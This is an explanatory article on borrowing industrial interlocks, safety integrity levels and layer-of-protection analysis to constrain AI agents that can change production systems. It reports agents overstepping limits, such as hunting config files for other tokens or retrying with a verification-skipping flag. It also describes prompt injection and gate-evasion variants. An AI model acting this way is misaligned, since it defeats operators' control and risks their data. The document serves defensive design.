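# Interlocks, zones and integrity levels for AI agents that can change production systems

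## Agents that can change production systems

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model generates a command or database query, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model then generates the next step. Many agents now have write access, which is permission to change or delete live systems and data, not just read them. Engineers call the live systems "production" to distinguish them from the copies used for development and testing. If an engineer tells an agent not to touch production, but the agent's credential (the key, token or role that identifies it to other systems) permits changes there, which of the two determines what happens?

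An agent's credentials determine which actions it can take, and its instructions only affect how likely it is to take them. AWS, the cloud provider, tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to set those permissions according to how much damage would be acceptable if the agent acted outside its intended use. For a conventional program, an engineer can read the code, list the calls it makes and grant permission for only those. An engineer can't list an agent's calls in advance, because the model chooses them at run time.

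Industrial engineers have worked with fallible controllers for much longer. In refineries and power stations, they use interlocks, which prevent an action or force a safe state whenever a defined condition holds. They group equipment with the same security requirements into zones and restrict the paths between them. They also assign each protective function a safety integrity level, which sets how reliable it must be. Whether any of these methods suit a controller built on a language model depends on how an agent's actions come about and where something could stop them.

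Agents with this kind of access are no longer rare. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reported a January survey of 228 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of these, 41% said their organisations ran agents for infrastructure or IT operations, 44% had agents that interacted with cloud infrastructure, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. A company that sells access management for agents sponsored the survey, so the last figure deserves some caution. Fewer organisations let agents change production unsupervised. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 27% of 140 respondents in August already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation. Those respondents were self-selected too. Anthropic (2026), in *Auto mode is now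 the default in Claude Code*, reported from usage records that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start with permission prompts switched off. Many of those sessions presumably touch nothing beyond a developer's own machine.

### From instruction to effect

For example, an engineer asks an agent to delete unused storage in a test environment, and the agent's standing instructions include the line "never change production". One storage folder is named like a test folder but holds customer records.

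The model receives the task and the rule as text, alongside file listings, earlier results and whatever else the agent has read. At this stage, only wording can prevent the mistake; a task that names the folders to delete leaves the model less to guess. The model may then ask the engineer about the odd folder or decline, in which case it deletes nothing. Otherwise, it outputs a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, here a delete operation and the folder's name.

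So far nothing has happened to the folder. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The action would stop here if nobody had connected a tool for it. But many agents have a command shell, which can run almost anything the machine can run. AWS notes that an agent with a shell can call the cloud's interfaces directly, bypassing the purpose-built tool servers and some of the controls that depend on them.

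The request goes next to the harness, the program around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness can hold the call until a person approves it, send it to a second model for judgement, or check it against written rules. It is usually the last component with access to both the engineer's original request and the proposed deletion.

If the harness runs the call, it sends a credential with it. If that credential covered only the test environment, the deletion would fail, whatever the model had concluded about the folder. AWS observes that developers often give an agent their own administrator role instead. Such roles are broad because the people who normally use them can exercise judgement. The agent that deleted a database at the software company PocketOS also had a credential that allowed it to do so.

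The call then reaches the provider's interface, which makes its own check. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the company's access service examines the principal (the person or application making the request), the action, the resource, environment data such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource, such as its tags. The service denies requests by default and allows what a policy grants, but an explicit denial overrides any grant. The instruction "Never change production" is not among those inputs. An administrator can enforce a small part of that instruction through a policy. AWS's own managed tool servers mark every request that passes through them, so a policy can deny deletions to marked requests while people keep the right to delete.

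Backups, a waiting period before permanent deletion or a prepared rollback may still limit the loss after the folder is deleted, but at that point they are repairing damage that has already happened.

### Where the controls sit

A prompt-level guardrail is a rule given to the model as text, like the line about production. It acts at the moment the model produces its output and works only if the model follows it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She has no objection to such text as guidance; her objection is to relying on it where a harder mechanism could do the job. (Usage varies: *AgentGuardian* (2026) applies the term "prompt-level guardrails" to filters that scan the text going into and out of a model, which are a different thing.)

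A model-based reviewer is a second language model or trained classifier that evaluates the agent's proposed actions. It sits at the harness, between the tool call and its execution. A policy gate can sit there too, but it is a deterministic program that checks each proposed action against written rules and can block it. The same action in the same circumstances always gets the same result. An architectural control is any limit enforced outside the model by permissions, network boundaries, code or hardware. Architectural controls include the policy gate, the choice of tools, the scope of the credential and the provider's own check.

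Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes a survey of agents in network and IT operations. The survey recommends a strict split between proposing changes and committing them. The model may investigate and draft a change, but it cannot write to production. A gate that the model does not control applies or rejects the change.

Prompt-level guardrails and model-based reviewers are probabilistic because a model makes the decision in both cases. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next from all the text it is given, and a rule is one part of that text. Adding the rule can change those probabilities greatly. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that agents without the written policy carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of threat episodes. With the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 still did so in about 15% of one set of episodes and 13% of another.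 Even if agents broke a rule only once in every thousand occasions, a company whose agents met 500 such occasions a day should expect a violation every two days.

Having a second model decide whether an agent may act changes how often failures occur, but not the kind of failure. The reviewer in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer still allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's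 recorded history. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands in a later test. The two figures do not measure progress because the later test used planted commands rather than real cases of overreach. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

A deterministic check has no such spread, but it can be wrong in the same way every time. "Determinism is not the same as correctness", as *ToolGuardian* (2026), which expresses security policy for agents as logical rules, puts it. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how far apart the two can be. They ran 33 effective attack variants against four gates of increasing strictness:

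| Gate | Variants admitted, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Naive checks on the arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on the arguments | 6 |
| Permissions bound to the particular task, with limits on where confidential data may go | 1 |

Much of the rest of the study simulates the model under attack, but this part used real code to check actions. The attacks exploited details of format. For example, an attacker could add an address to a list of recipients, write a file path that leads outside the permitted folder, or send a setpoint (the target value for a physical process) as text where the check expects a number. Even the strictest gate could not stop a permitted action with false content, such as a routine report with invented findings.

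The opposite view is strongest on that last gap. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should not depend solely on static access controls, and that safety should come from the agent's own capacity to anticipate failures and regulate itself. This is probably right for the content of a report, since no permission system can tell a true report from a false one. The argument is weaker for deleting a database, because a program can apply a concrete rule, while a self-regulating model's judgement would still vary with what it reads. A flaw in a gate is also easier to deal with than a lapse of judgement, because an engineer who finds it can reproduce it, fix it and test that it stays fixed, though an attacker who finds it first can exploit it just as reliably.

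### Honest error, prompt injection and overreach

The agent that deletes the misnamed folder makes an honest error, because it is trying to do what the user wants but has a fact wrong. Anthropic describes a similar case from its internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's. A rule against touching production gives little protection here, because the agent has already misclassified what the rule should protect.

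Prompt injection is hostile text in an agent's inputs that redirects it from the user's task to an attacker's. A model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page or log entry can work as a command. Agents in IT operations are particularly exposed because they act on tickets, runbooks (written procedures for handling incidents) and chat transcripts that outsiders may be able to influence. The attacker can use the agent's existing credentials without stealing any. Help Net Security calls this a confused-deputy problem, in which someone tricks an authorised program into misusing its privileges.

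An agent overreaches when it pursues the user's goal beyond its authority, though it may have the facts right. Anthropic describes one agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, and another that retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips verification. The company lists a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own, as a separate threat that it was not seeing in practice at the time of writing. For control, the two threats can be grouped together because the defence against both is to block the action.

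A narrow credential limits the damage from all of these, even when nobody knows which one is happening. This works only if the agent cannot find a broader credential, and the agent with the authentication error went looking for one.

### The outline of an industrial plant

In a vessel where a chemical reaction gives off heat, sensors measure the temperature, pressure and level. The ordinary control system continually compares each measurement with its setpoint and automatically adjusts valves to reduce the difference. Operators in a control room watch the trends, change setpoints and respond to alarms.

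The vessel also has a safety system, usually with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, which does nothing during normal operation. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the safety system cuts the feed and brings the vessel to a safe state that engineers chose in advance, whatever commands the controller or the operator gives. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the control system does not also disable the protection.

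An agent belongs on the ordinary-control side of this plant, somewhere between the control system and the operator. Like the control system, it works in a closed loop, reading a log or a measurement, acting, and reading the result. But it also has to interpret goals given in words, as the operator does. A rule in its prompt corresponds to a page of the operating procedures. The nearest counterparts to the safety system are policy gates, narrow credentials and the provider's own checks, which come further along the chain.

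The comparison does not hold for reach. A plant controller can move only the valves wired to it, whereas an agent with a shell and a broad credential can change anything the credential covers, possibly including its own safeguards. Anthropic explains that the default rules for Claude Code's reviewer therefore block attempts to disable logging or modify the agent's own permission settings.

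## Interlocks and what makes them independent

The safety system that cuts the feed to a reaction vessel is a chain of three parts: a pressure sensor, a logic solver (an industrial computer or just a few relays) that checks the reading against the limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that the logic solver moves. Engineers specify the whole chain in one sentence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) gives the example of closing a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. It reprints the guidance to IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in the process industry. The Bureau's *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the requirements. Both carry the 2003 text.

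### Permissives, trips and failures

Some interlocks are permissives, which block an action until a condition holds. For instance, an operator can't light a burner until a fan has cleared the furnace of gas. Others are trips, which stop a running process when a measurement crosses a limit. HSE, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, makes the same distinction but uses the word "interlock" only for permissives. A permissive resets itself once its condition holds, but HSE advises that a trip should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. If a trip stops the feed because the pressure is too high, the pressure will fall, and a trip that reset itself would then restart the process with the original fault still there.

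An interlock can miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. A stirrer that has lost its blades still turns, so HSE recommends measuring the torque on the shaft instead of its speed. It also prefers measuring the flow of cooling water to relying on a signal that the pump has stopped. Similarly, a copy of the data that someone has restored is better evidence of a working backup than an agent's statement that a backup exists.

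Engineers also decide what happens when the interlock itself breaks. In a fail-safe design, a loss of power or signal has the same result as a trip. A common arrangement uses air pressure to hold a valve open against a spring, so the spring shuts the valve if the air supply fails. Engineers make a similar decision about sensors, because a transmitter can fail towards the trip condition or away from it. If it fails away from the trip condition, an operator needs an alarm and the training to respond. The software equivalent is to refuse an action when the check on it cannot run. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype for cloud infrastructure that denies any request it cannot parse or finish checking.

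Maintenance staff sometimes have to switch an interlock off, for example to test a sensor while the plant is running. IEC 61511 allows this under certain conditions. A key lock or password protects the bypass switch, operators must know when any part of the system is out of service, and alarms and manual shutdown should keep working. The specification must state how each bypass will end. If staff keep the plant running while they repair a faulty part that has no spare, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the working interlock did. HSE also asks companies to authorise, record and review every override. By contrast, the agent that retried a failed deployment used a flag that skips verification, which was a bypass the controller could operate for itself.

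A safety system rarely has to act, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years. Proof tests are meant to find these hidden faults. The requirements reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards include a written procedure for testing the entire chain from sensor to valve and, normally, a full retest after any change to the logic. HSE wants tests under the conditions of a real trip wherever that is safe. It does not accept moving a valve part of the way during normal operation as a proof test, and it notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of the chain. Similarly, a software team that only checks whether its policy file contains the right rule has not tested the mechanism that enforces it.

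### Why engineers separate protection from control

Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a tank with a single level sensor that serves both the ordinary controller and the high-level trip. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the inlet valve to refill the tank, and the trip does nothing as the tank overfills because it depends on the same false reading. This single fault both creates a demand, which is an occasion when the plant needs its protection, and disables that protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

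IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. Under IEC 61511, a company that does not build its ordinary control system to the safety standard must keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. This is partly for practical reasons, since engineers adjust control systems often and separation lets them do so without applying the stricter safety rules to every change. Separation also makes the safety system easier to validate. The makers of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had left much of its protection to the same software that ran the machine.

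Independence under the standard covers access as well as failures. When one system carries both ordinary and safety functions, neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor "the programming access to the non-safety software functions" must be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The access requirement matters for agents because an agent with a shell normally has programming access.

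The guidance allows the two systems to share a location if the equipment and procedures keep faults and maintenance in one from affecting the other. It also distinguishes between identical separation, which uses the same technology for both systems, and diverse separation, which uses different technology. Two identical devices protect against random breakdowns, since they seldom wear out at the same moment, but both will contain any design error. Using different technology reduces that risk. Sensors from different manufacturers may still add little protection if they use the same type of connection to the process, because a blockage that stops one can stop the other. HSE describes duplicate control processors that monitor each other as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure".

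The 2003 requirements also restrict what can act as the logic solver. If a company wants to use a general-purpose industrial controller on the strength of its past record at SIL 2, the second of the standard's four reliability levels, the assessment has to show that the device "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". The company also has to understand the device's unsafe failure modes. HSE describes expert systems as normally tools to support operators, and treats their use for direct process control as novel. Nobody wrote these rules with language models in mind, but it is also hard to know how a language model fails. The restriction applies to the protective device, so it is an argument against relying on a model-based reviewer as the interlock, but it doesn't settle whether a model can be the controller.

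### Testing a safeguard for independence

Before counting a safeguard towards a plant's protection, an analyst has to show that it is an independent protection layer. Such a layer works regardless of what started the accident and of whether other safeguards fail. The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003) sets out the tests, along with a minimum reduction in risk:

- **Specific:** its designers built it solely to prevent one hazardous event or limit its consequences.
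- **Independent:** it does not depend on the other layers that protect against that event.
- **Dependable:** people can count on it to do what its designers intended, and the design deals with both random and systematic failures.
- **Auditable:** its design makes regular testing possible.

GE's *LOPA workflow*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, lists the same requirements. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard may qualify for one accident scenario but not another, so an analyst has to name the event first. The event can be a financial loss, because IEC (2016), which replaced the 2003 edition, allows companies to apply this part of the standard to protecting assets as well as people. The example here is an agent deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) that holds live data.

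The instruction "never change production" covers thousands of possible actions, and the model has to work out which ones. A rule at the provider's interface can be more specific, such as one that prevents a single role in a single account from deleting volumes.

Many safeguards for agents are not fully independent of the agent. A prompt rule depends on the model whose mistake it is supposed to prevent, much as the tank's trip depended on the same stuck sensor as its controller. A reviewer may use a different model but read the same ticket or log as the agent. Text that misleads the agent can then mislead the reviewer too, just as one blockage can stop two makes of sensor. Anthropic reduces this overlap by removing the agent's own prose from what its reviewer reads, but both still read the user's messages.

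Safeguards that look separate can depend on the same credential, machine or configuration file. If the agent's credential allows it to delete the backups, they are not an independent layer against that agent, however many copies exist. A gate that runs on the agent's machine may fail when the agent stops the wrong process or fills the disk. If the agent and the gate both take their list of production volumes from one configuration file, an error in that file affects both.

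An analyst also has to check whether the agent can edit the safeguard. IEC 61511 requires the operator interface to prevent changes to the safety program, and it normally requires write protection on sensors that someone could alter remotely. If the ordinary control system passes operators' bypass selections to the safety system, the control system becomes safety-related too, because its failures can now disable the protection. Similarly, if a code repository holds both an application and the policy file for a gate, an agent that can merge changes to that repository controls the policy, even if the gate runs somewhere the agent cannot reach. HSE also warns that a remote diagnostic link restricted to monitoring might operate outside that restriction when something goes wrong. An agent with read access poses the same risk if its machine also stores an administrator's key.

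A prompt rule is difficult to make dependable because its failure rate changes with the model, the wording and whatever else the agent has read. Claude Sonnet 5's violation rates in *AgentPolicyForge* are for that model on particular sets of tasks, so an analyst could not use them for another deployment. A rule at the provider's interface can also contain mistakes, but they don't vary in this way.

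An engineer can test the provider's rule without running the agent, by sending a deletion request for a dummy volume with the agent's credential and checking that the provider refuses it. Testing a prompt rule requires running the agent, and even a hundred correct refusals are weak evidence about the next request, because the agent may have read a different ticket by then. A new version of the model would also count as a change to the logic, which in a plant would normally mean testing everything again.

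A system prompt therefore fails as an independent protection layer against this event, but a good one still makes dangerous requests rarer. Alarm systems are similar in that, as HSE notes, they are not normally safety systems but help operators reduce the number of demands on safety systems.

A rule at the provider's interface can count as independent if the agent's role can't change the policy or obtain another role that can. The rule must also depend on facts that the agent can't alter. If it protects volumes with a "production" tag and the agent may edit tags, the agent can remove the protection in one step. The rule must also cover every route that the agent could use. A rule that denies only requests marked by AWS's managed tool servers would miss a deletion that the agent sends from a shell.

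### An interlock on deleting a storage volume

Suppose a company wants an agent to clear out unused storage volumes. The agent has no permission to delete anything, so it sends a request to a gate, which checks the request and is the only component with that permission. A prototype by He and Yu works this way. The agent submits a structured proposal that names the action, the target and a justification. The control layer checks the proposal against the true state of the system and, if it approves, creates a short-lived credential for that action alone.

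The table shows such an interlock as a plant's cause-and-effect chart would. The time limits and quantities are examples, and a company would set its own from its record of past deletions.

| Condition sensed | Source of the reading | Action | Safe state | Who may bypass it, and for how long | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine is using the volume or has written to it in the past 14 days | The provider's connection and activity records | Refuse the deletion | Volume unchanged | On-call storage engineer, for one named volume, for one hour | Weekly: request deletion of a dummy volume that is in use |
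| No backup has passed a restore test in the past seven days | Backup service in an account that the agent cannot write to | Refuse the deletion | Volume unchanged | Two engineers together, for one named volume, for one hour | Monthly: withhold the dummy volume's backup and request deletion |
| The gate cannot obtain a reading | The gate's own timer | Refuse the deletion and alert an engineer | Volume unchanged | On-call storage engineer, for one named volume, for one hour | Monthly: cut the gate off from the backup records |
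| The gate has approved a deletion | The gate's approval log | Make the volume unavailable but keep its data for 14 days | Data recoverable | Data-protection lead, for one named volume, for one day, where the law requires prompt erasure | Monthly: restore a deleted dummy volume and compare its contents |
| Agents have together requested more than five deletions in an hour | The provider's request log | Suspend deletion by all agents until an engineer resets it | No further deletions; reading continues | Storage lead, who may raise the limit for a planned clean-up, for two hours | Monthly: request six deletions of dummy volumes |

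None of these readings comes from the agent or depends on the volume's name, so a check on recent activity could catch a mistake like the one with the misnamed folder without any information about the contents.

Delayed deletion limits the consequences of an error, rather than preventing it, by giving people time to notice, so it works only if somebody notices within the 14 days. Making the volume unavailable at once helps, because a program that needs it will fail while the data still exist. An archive that staff open once a year would give no such warning, so it needs a longer delay. The delay protects against the agent only if the agent lacks permission to erase the retained data early.

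The limit on the number of deletions is meant to contain a runaway loop or an injected instruction to delete everything, but it can't protect the first five volumes deleted. The count covers all agents together because one task may use several agents with separate credentials. An attacker or agent that deletes volumes slowly could stay below the limit, so the other interlocks have to check each deletion individually.

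These protections cover only the delete operation. An agent that can log in to a machine could erase the files on a connected volume without deleting the volume, and an agent that controls encryption keys could destroy the key that makes the data readable. He and Yu acknowledge this limit in their own design. Their guarantees hold only if every change goes through the control layer, so they keep all credentials that can make changes in that layer. A company that can't do the same has to find every other route by which an agent could destroy data, and either remove the access or give that route its own interlock.

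He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 requests for simulated cloud operations, 2,500 of them unsafe. Written policy rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests. A further check blocked the other 175 because the agent's stated reason contradicted the system's measurements. For example, an agent might propose shutting down a machine because of high processor load when the load is 15%. All 7,500 harmless requests ran, and the checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The researchers assembled both the requests and the gate, so the perfect score mostly shows that the gate handles the problems its designers anticipated. An agent that gave a true reason for deleting the wrong thing could still pass the check on reasons.

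### When stopping is unsafe

Refusing to delete a volume does little harm, since the data remain and the company just pays for storage a little longer. Many infrastructure changes have no such safe state. If an interlock stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some programs will look for a customer in the old database and others in the new one, and neither will be complete. If it stops an agent that has cancelled an old password before all the servers have the new one, the servers still using the old password will be locked out.

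Process engineers face a similar problem. Some chemical reactions need constant stirring and cooling, and HSE notes that losing either can start a runaway reaction. Preventing harm may then require continuing to cool the vessel or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction, which requires reliable supplies of power and water. IEC 61511 requires engineers to define the safe state separately for each safety function. They must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels venting to the same flare. If reaching the safe state takes several steps, the specification should give their order. The safe state isn't always a complete stop. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, cutting the flow in a heating process to below 10% within a minute may be enough.

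Engineers often have to work out a plant's safe states because they aren't obvious. The harder problem for agents is how often someone would have to repeat that work. Plant engineers can study equipment that will run in much the same way for years, but an agent may write a new migration every afternoon, and nobody will carry out a full hazard study for each one.

The simplest answer is to refuse before the first step. A permissive on starting the migration can check for a tested backup, enough disk space and a rollback plan, and if it blocks the start, nothing is left half-finished. It helps to make the change in stages, perhaps starting with one server or 1% of the records, so that a stop affects only a small part of the system. The steps can also be reversible. The agent copies the records, and programs write to both databases until the new one is shown to work, so the old one stays complete.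 The service then works at each pause between steps, and the gate can require the plan to list these stopping points in advance. Deleting the old database is the irreversible step, and it can go through the same kind of interlock as the storage volume.

With such a plan, an interlock can let the current step finish, refuse the next one and call an engineer, instead of stopping the work immediately. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents in general. The design limits how long an agent may act before a checkpoint, and if conditions become unsuitable, it can restrict the plan, hand control to a person or bring the system to a state of minimal risk. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, one of which is closed for a clinical procedure. The system blocks that visit and lets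 the robot continue with the other two.

The paper's main argument also shows why a check at the start isn't enough. The information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. A checker can compare a plan with the user's instructions before the agent observes anything, but it can't know then whether the room will be open, or whether a disk will fill up halfway through a migration. The paper is a position paper and leaves open, among other problems, how to estimate the reliability of each layer. Holding an action can also cause problems. A paused migration may keep records locked that other programs need, so the hold needs a time limit and a prepared rollback.

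An interlock will also sometimes trip falsely and stop safe work. In a plant, each false trip can mean lost production, so IEC 61511 requires the specification to include a maximum rate of false trips. Operators also have to analyse the causes of those that happen. One remedy is voting, where the interlock trips only if at least two of three sensors agree, so one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a real trip. A gate could apply the same rule when checking whether a volume is in use, if it had three records that did not all depend on one source.

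The harm from a false refusal depends on the action. Delaying a deletion by an hour does almost no harm, so the gate should refuse whenever there is doubt. But if an agent restarts failed servers, a false refusal prolongs the outage. It may be better to allow that agent a few restarts even when a reading is missing, and to refuse only when the number of restarts becomes suspicious. Frequent false refusals also give staff a reason to leave the bypass on, which is why every bypass in the table expires automatically.

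## Safety integrity levels and the arithmetic of layered protection

Even a fully independent interlock can fail when the plant needs it, so engineers also decide how often it may fail. IEC 61508 divides the permitted failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the easiest to meet, to SIL 4, the hardest. If the plant needs a protective function less than once a year on average, engineers use its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. If demands come more often, or the function works continuously, they count dangerous failures per hour instead, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect the plant.

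| Level | PFD, with less than one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, with more frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, may fail once in 200 demands, so it makes the accident 200 times rarer, which engineers call a risk reduction factor of 200. Lundteigen (2026), in the textbook chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

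### A level for a function, not for an agent

A SIL applies to a single safety function, such as closing one valve at 100 bar. Lundteigen stresses that it doesn't apply even to the safety system that carries out the function. Manufacturers sell sensors and controllers with SIL certificates, but HSE warns that buyers must still confirm the level for the complete function. Calling an agent or a model "SIL 2" is therefore meaningless. A company could assign SIL 1 to a function such as "refuse to delete any volume that a machine has written to in the past 14 days", but it would have to show that the whole chain meets that level, from the activity records through the gate to the interface that carries out the refusal.

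A level also sets rules for how people design, build and maintain the function. Failure probabilities describe random breakdowns fairly well but are less useful for design errors, which recur whenever the same condition arises. Lundteigen explains that a PFD leaves out some kinds of failure and gives engineers little guidance on software, procedures or tools. The level's requirements fill that gap and get stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A company can't reach SIL 3 through frequent testing alone if nobody controlled how the gate's rules were written.

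Before the 1980s, the logic in safety systems consisted of relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to check and easier to change than wiring, and could hide a fault for years until particular conditions triggered it. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave the industry a way to use software in protection by controlling how people developed it. A small policy gate could go through the same process, because its developers can specify what it should do with each kind of request. It is much harder to see how a language model could, because nobody can write such a specification for a program that accepts any text.

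### Test intervals and multiplication

Proof tests limit how long a hidden failure can last. Suppose that such failures happen at random and that engineers test the function at regular intervals. On average, a failure will happen halfway between two tests, so the function will be out of action for half an interval. This gives a common approximation:

PFD ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

A shut-off valve that fails once in 50 years has a failure rate of 0.02 a year. With yearly tests, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01, and testing every six months halves that. The approximation assumes that each test finds every fault, that repairs are quick and that a failure between two tests is unlikely. The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, also account for repair time and faults the equipment detects itself.

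Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) calculates accident frequency by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the probability that each independent layer fails. In Lundteigen's example, the outlet valve of a tank closes unexpectedly once a year and the pressure rises. A safety function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 shuts the inlet, and a mechanical relief valve fails one time in ten. The tank therefore goes over pressure 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

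A real accident usually has several possible causes. The analyst does the multiplication for each one, adds up the results and compares the total with the frequency the company will tolerate. In a fuller version of the example, the total was once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000 years. Adding another function with a PFD of 0.05 reduced the total to once in 16,667 years, which met the target.

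### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. An agent makes 73,000 changes a year, or 200 a day, and one in 10,000 of them would destroy production data. That makes 7.3 demands a year on the company's safeguards. The company will tolerate 0.01 losses a year, or one a century, so the safeguards have to stop all but one in 730 of the destructive changes.

The company has a policy gate that checks every change, and the company also delays permanent deletion by 14 days. Gaps in the gate's rules let through 1% of destructive changes. The gate also fails silently 0.1 times a year, for instance when an update leaves it running with no rules loaded, and it then approves everything until a test finds the fault. Delayed deletion fails 10% of the time, mostly because nobody notices the deletion in time. HSE also gives 10% as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system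 fails to act correctly when action is needed. It accepts 1% at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

If engineers test the gate every quarter, its undetected failures contribute 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or 0.0125, to its PFD. The gaps in the rules add 0.01, for a total of 0.0225. The company then loses data 7.3 × 0.0225 × 0.1 times a year, which is about 0.016, or once in 61 years, and misses the target.

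With a daily test, undetected gate failures add only about 0.0001 to the gate's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which falls to 0.0101. That gives about 0.007 losses a year, or one every 135 years, which meets the target. Testing every 27 days would only just meet it. Testing more than once a day would barely lower the PFD, because a dummy deletion tests whether the gate is working and can't reveal missing rules. To reduce losses further, the company would need better rules or a better way of noticing bad deletions.

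This calculation does not credit the prompt as a separate layer of protection, because the rate of one in 10,000 describes the agent with its prompt in place. The 7.3 demands therefore already exclude the mistakes that the prompt prevented. If the company has evidence that a better prompt halves the rate, it can enter 3.65 demands instead.

The gate faces 7.3 demands a year, well past the limit of one, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table. It fails silently 0.1 times a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is just too often for SIL 1. If engineers test the gate only once a year, multiplying the demand rate by the share of time the gate spends failed gives 0.37 unblocked destructive changes a year, even though the gate fails only once in ten years. That calculation assumes that several changes get through after each failure before anyone notices, but in practice people might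 well notice after the first. High-demand systems therefore have a separate measure, because the failure rate is a better guide than the share of time spent failed when demands are frequent.

Frequent checks still help in high-demand mode if they find the fault before the next demand. The destructive changes come about 50 days apart, so a daily test would find a failed gate in time in about 99 cases out of 100. HSE notes that the integrity of such systems depends heavily on how often automatic checks run and how quickly someone repairs the fault. Delayed deletion has to handle only the changes the gate lets through, fewer than one a year, so PFD is the right measure for it.

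### When safeguards fail together

Now suppose the company replaces the gate with a model-based reviewer. When its errors are independent of the agent's, the reviewer misses 5% of destructive changes, which is better than either rate Anthropic measured for its own reviewer. Suppose also that 30% of the agent's errors have a cause that misleads the reviewer too, such as a ticket that wrongly lists a live database as retired. The reviewer approves all of those and 5% of the other 70%, which adds 3.5%, so it lets through 33.5% in total.

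The company now loses data about 0.24 times a year (7.3 × 0.335 × 0.1), or roughly once every four years. An analyst who ignored the shared cause would have multiplied by 0.05 instead of 0.335 and predicted 0.037 losses a year. A better reviewer would hardly help, because even if it caught every error in the other 70%, the shared 30% would still cause about 0.22 losses a year. To meet the target, the company would have to cut the shared part to below 1.4%, for example by making the reviewer check the database's own connection records instead of reading the ticket.

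Engineers express common-cause failure with a beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect all the redundant parts at once. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* splits a duplicated device's probability of failure on demand (PFD) into one term for two separate failures that happen to overlap and another for shared failures. Duplication makes the overlap term very small but does not reduce the shared term.

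The company could, for example, run two copies of the gate, test them quarterly and require both to approve each change. If each copy is out of action 1.25% of the time and the copies fail independently, both will be out of action only about 0.02% of the time. If 10% of the failures have a shared cause, such as one bad update, the figure rises to 0.14%, which is still only about a ninth of the figure for one copy. But both copies have the same rules, so the 1% of changes that pass through gaps in those rules will pass through both. The company would therefore expect about 0.008 losses a year, slightly more than with a single gate tested every day.

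The original example also contains a shared cause. An archive that staff open once a year shows no recent activity for the gate to detect, and nobody is likely to miss it within 14 days. If half of the changes that get through the gaps involve such archives, and nobody notices those in time, the arrangement with daily tests loses data about 0.04 times a year instead of 0.007. That is four times the target, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on paper (the gate still misses 1%).

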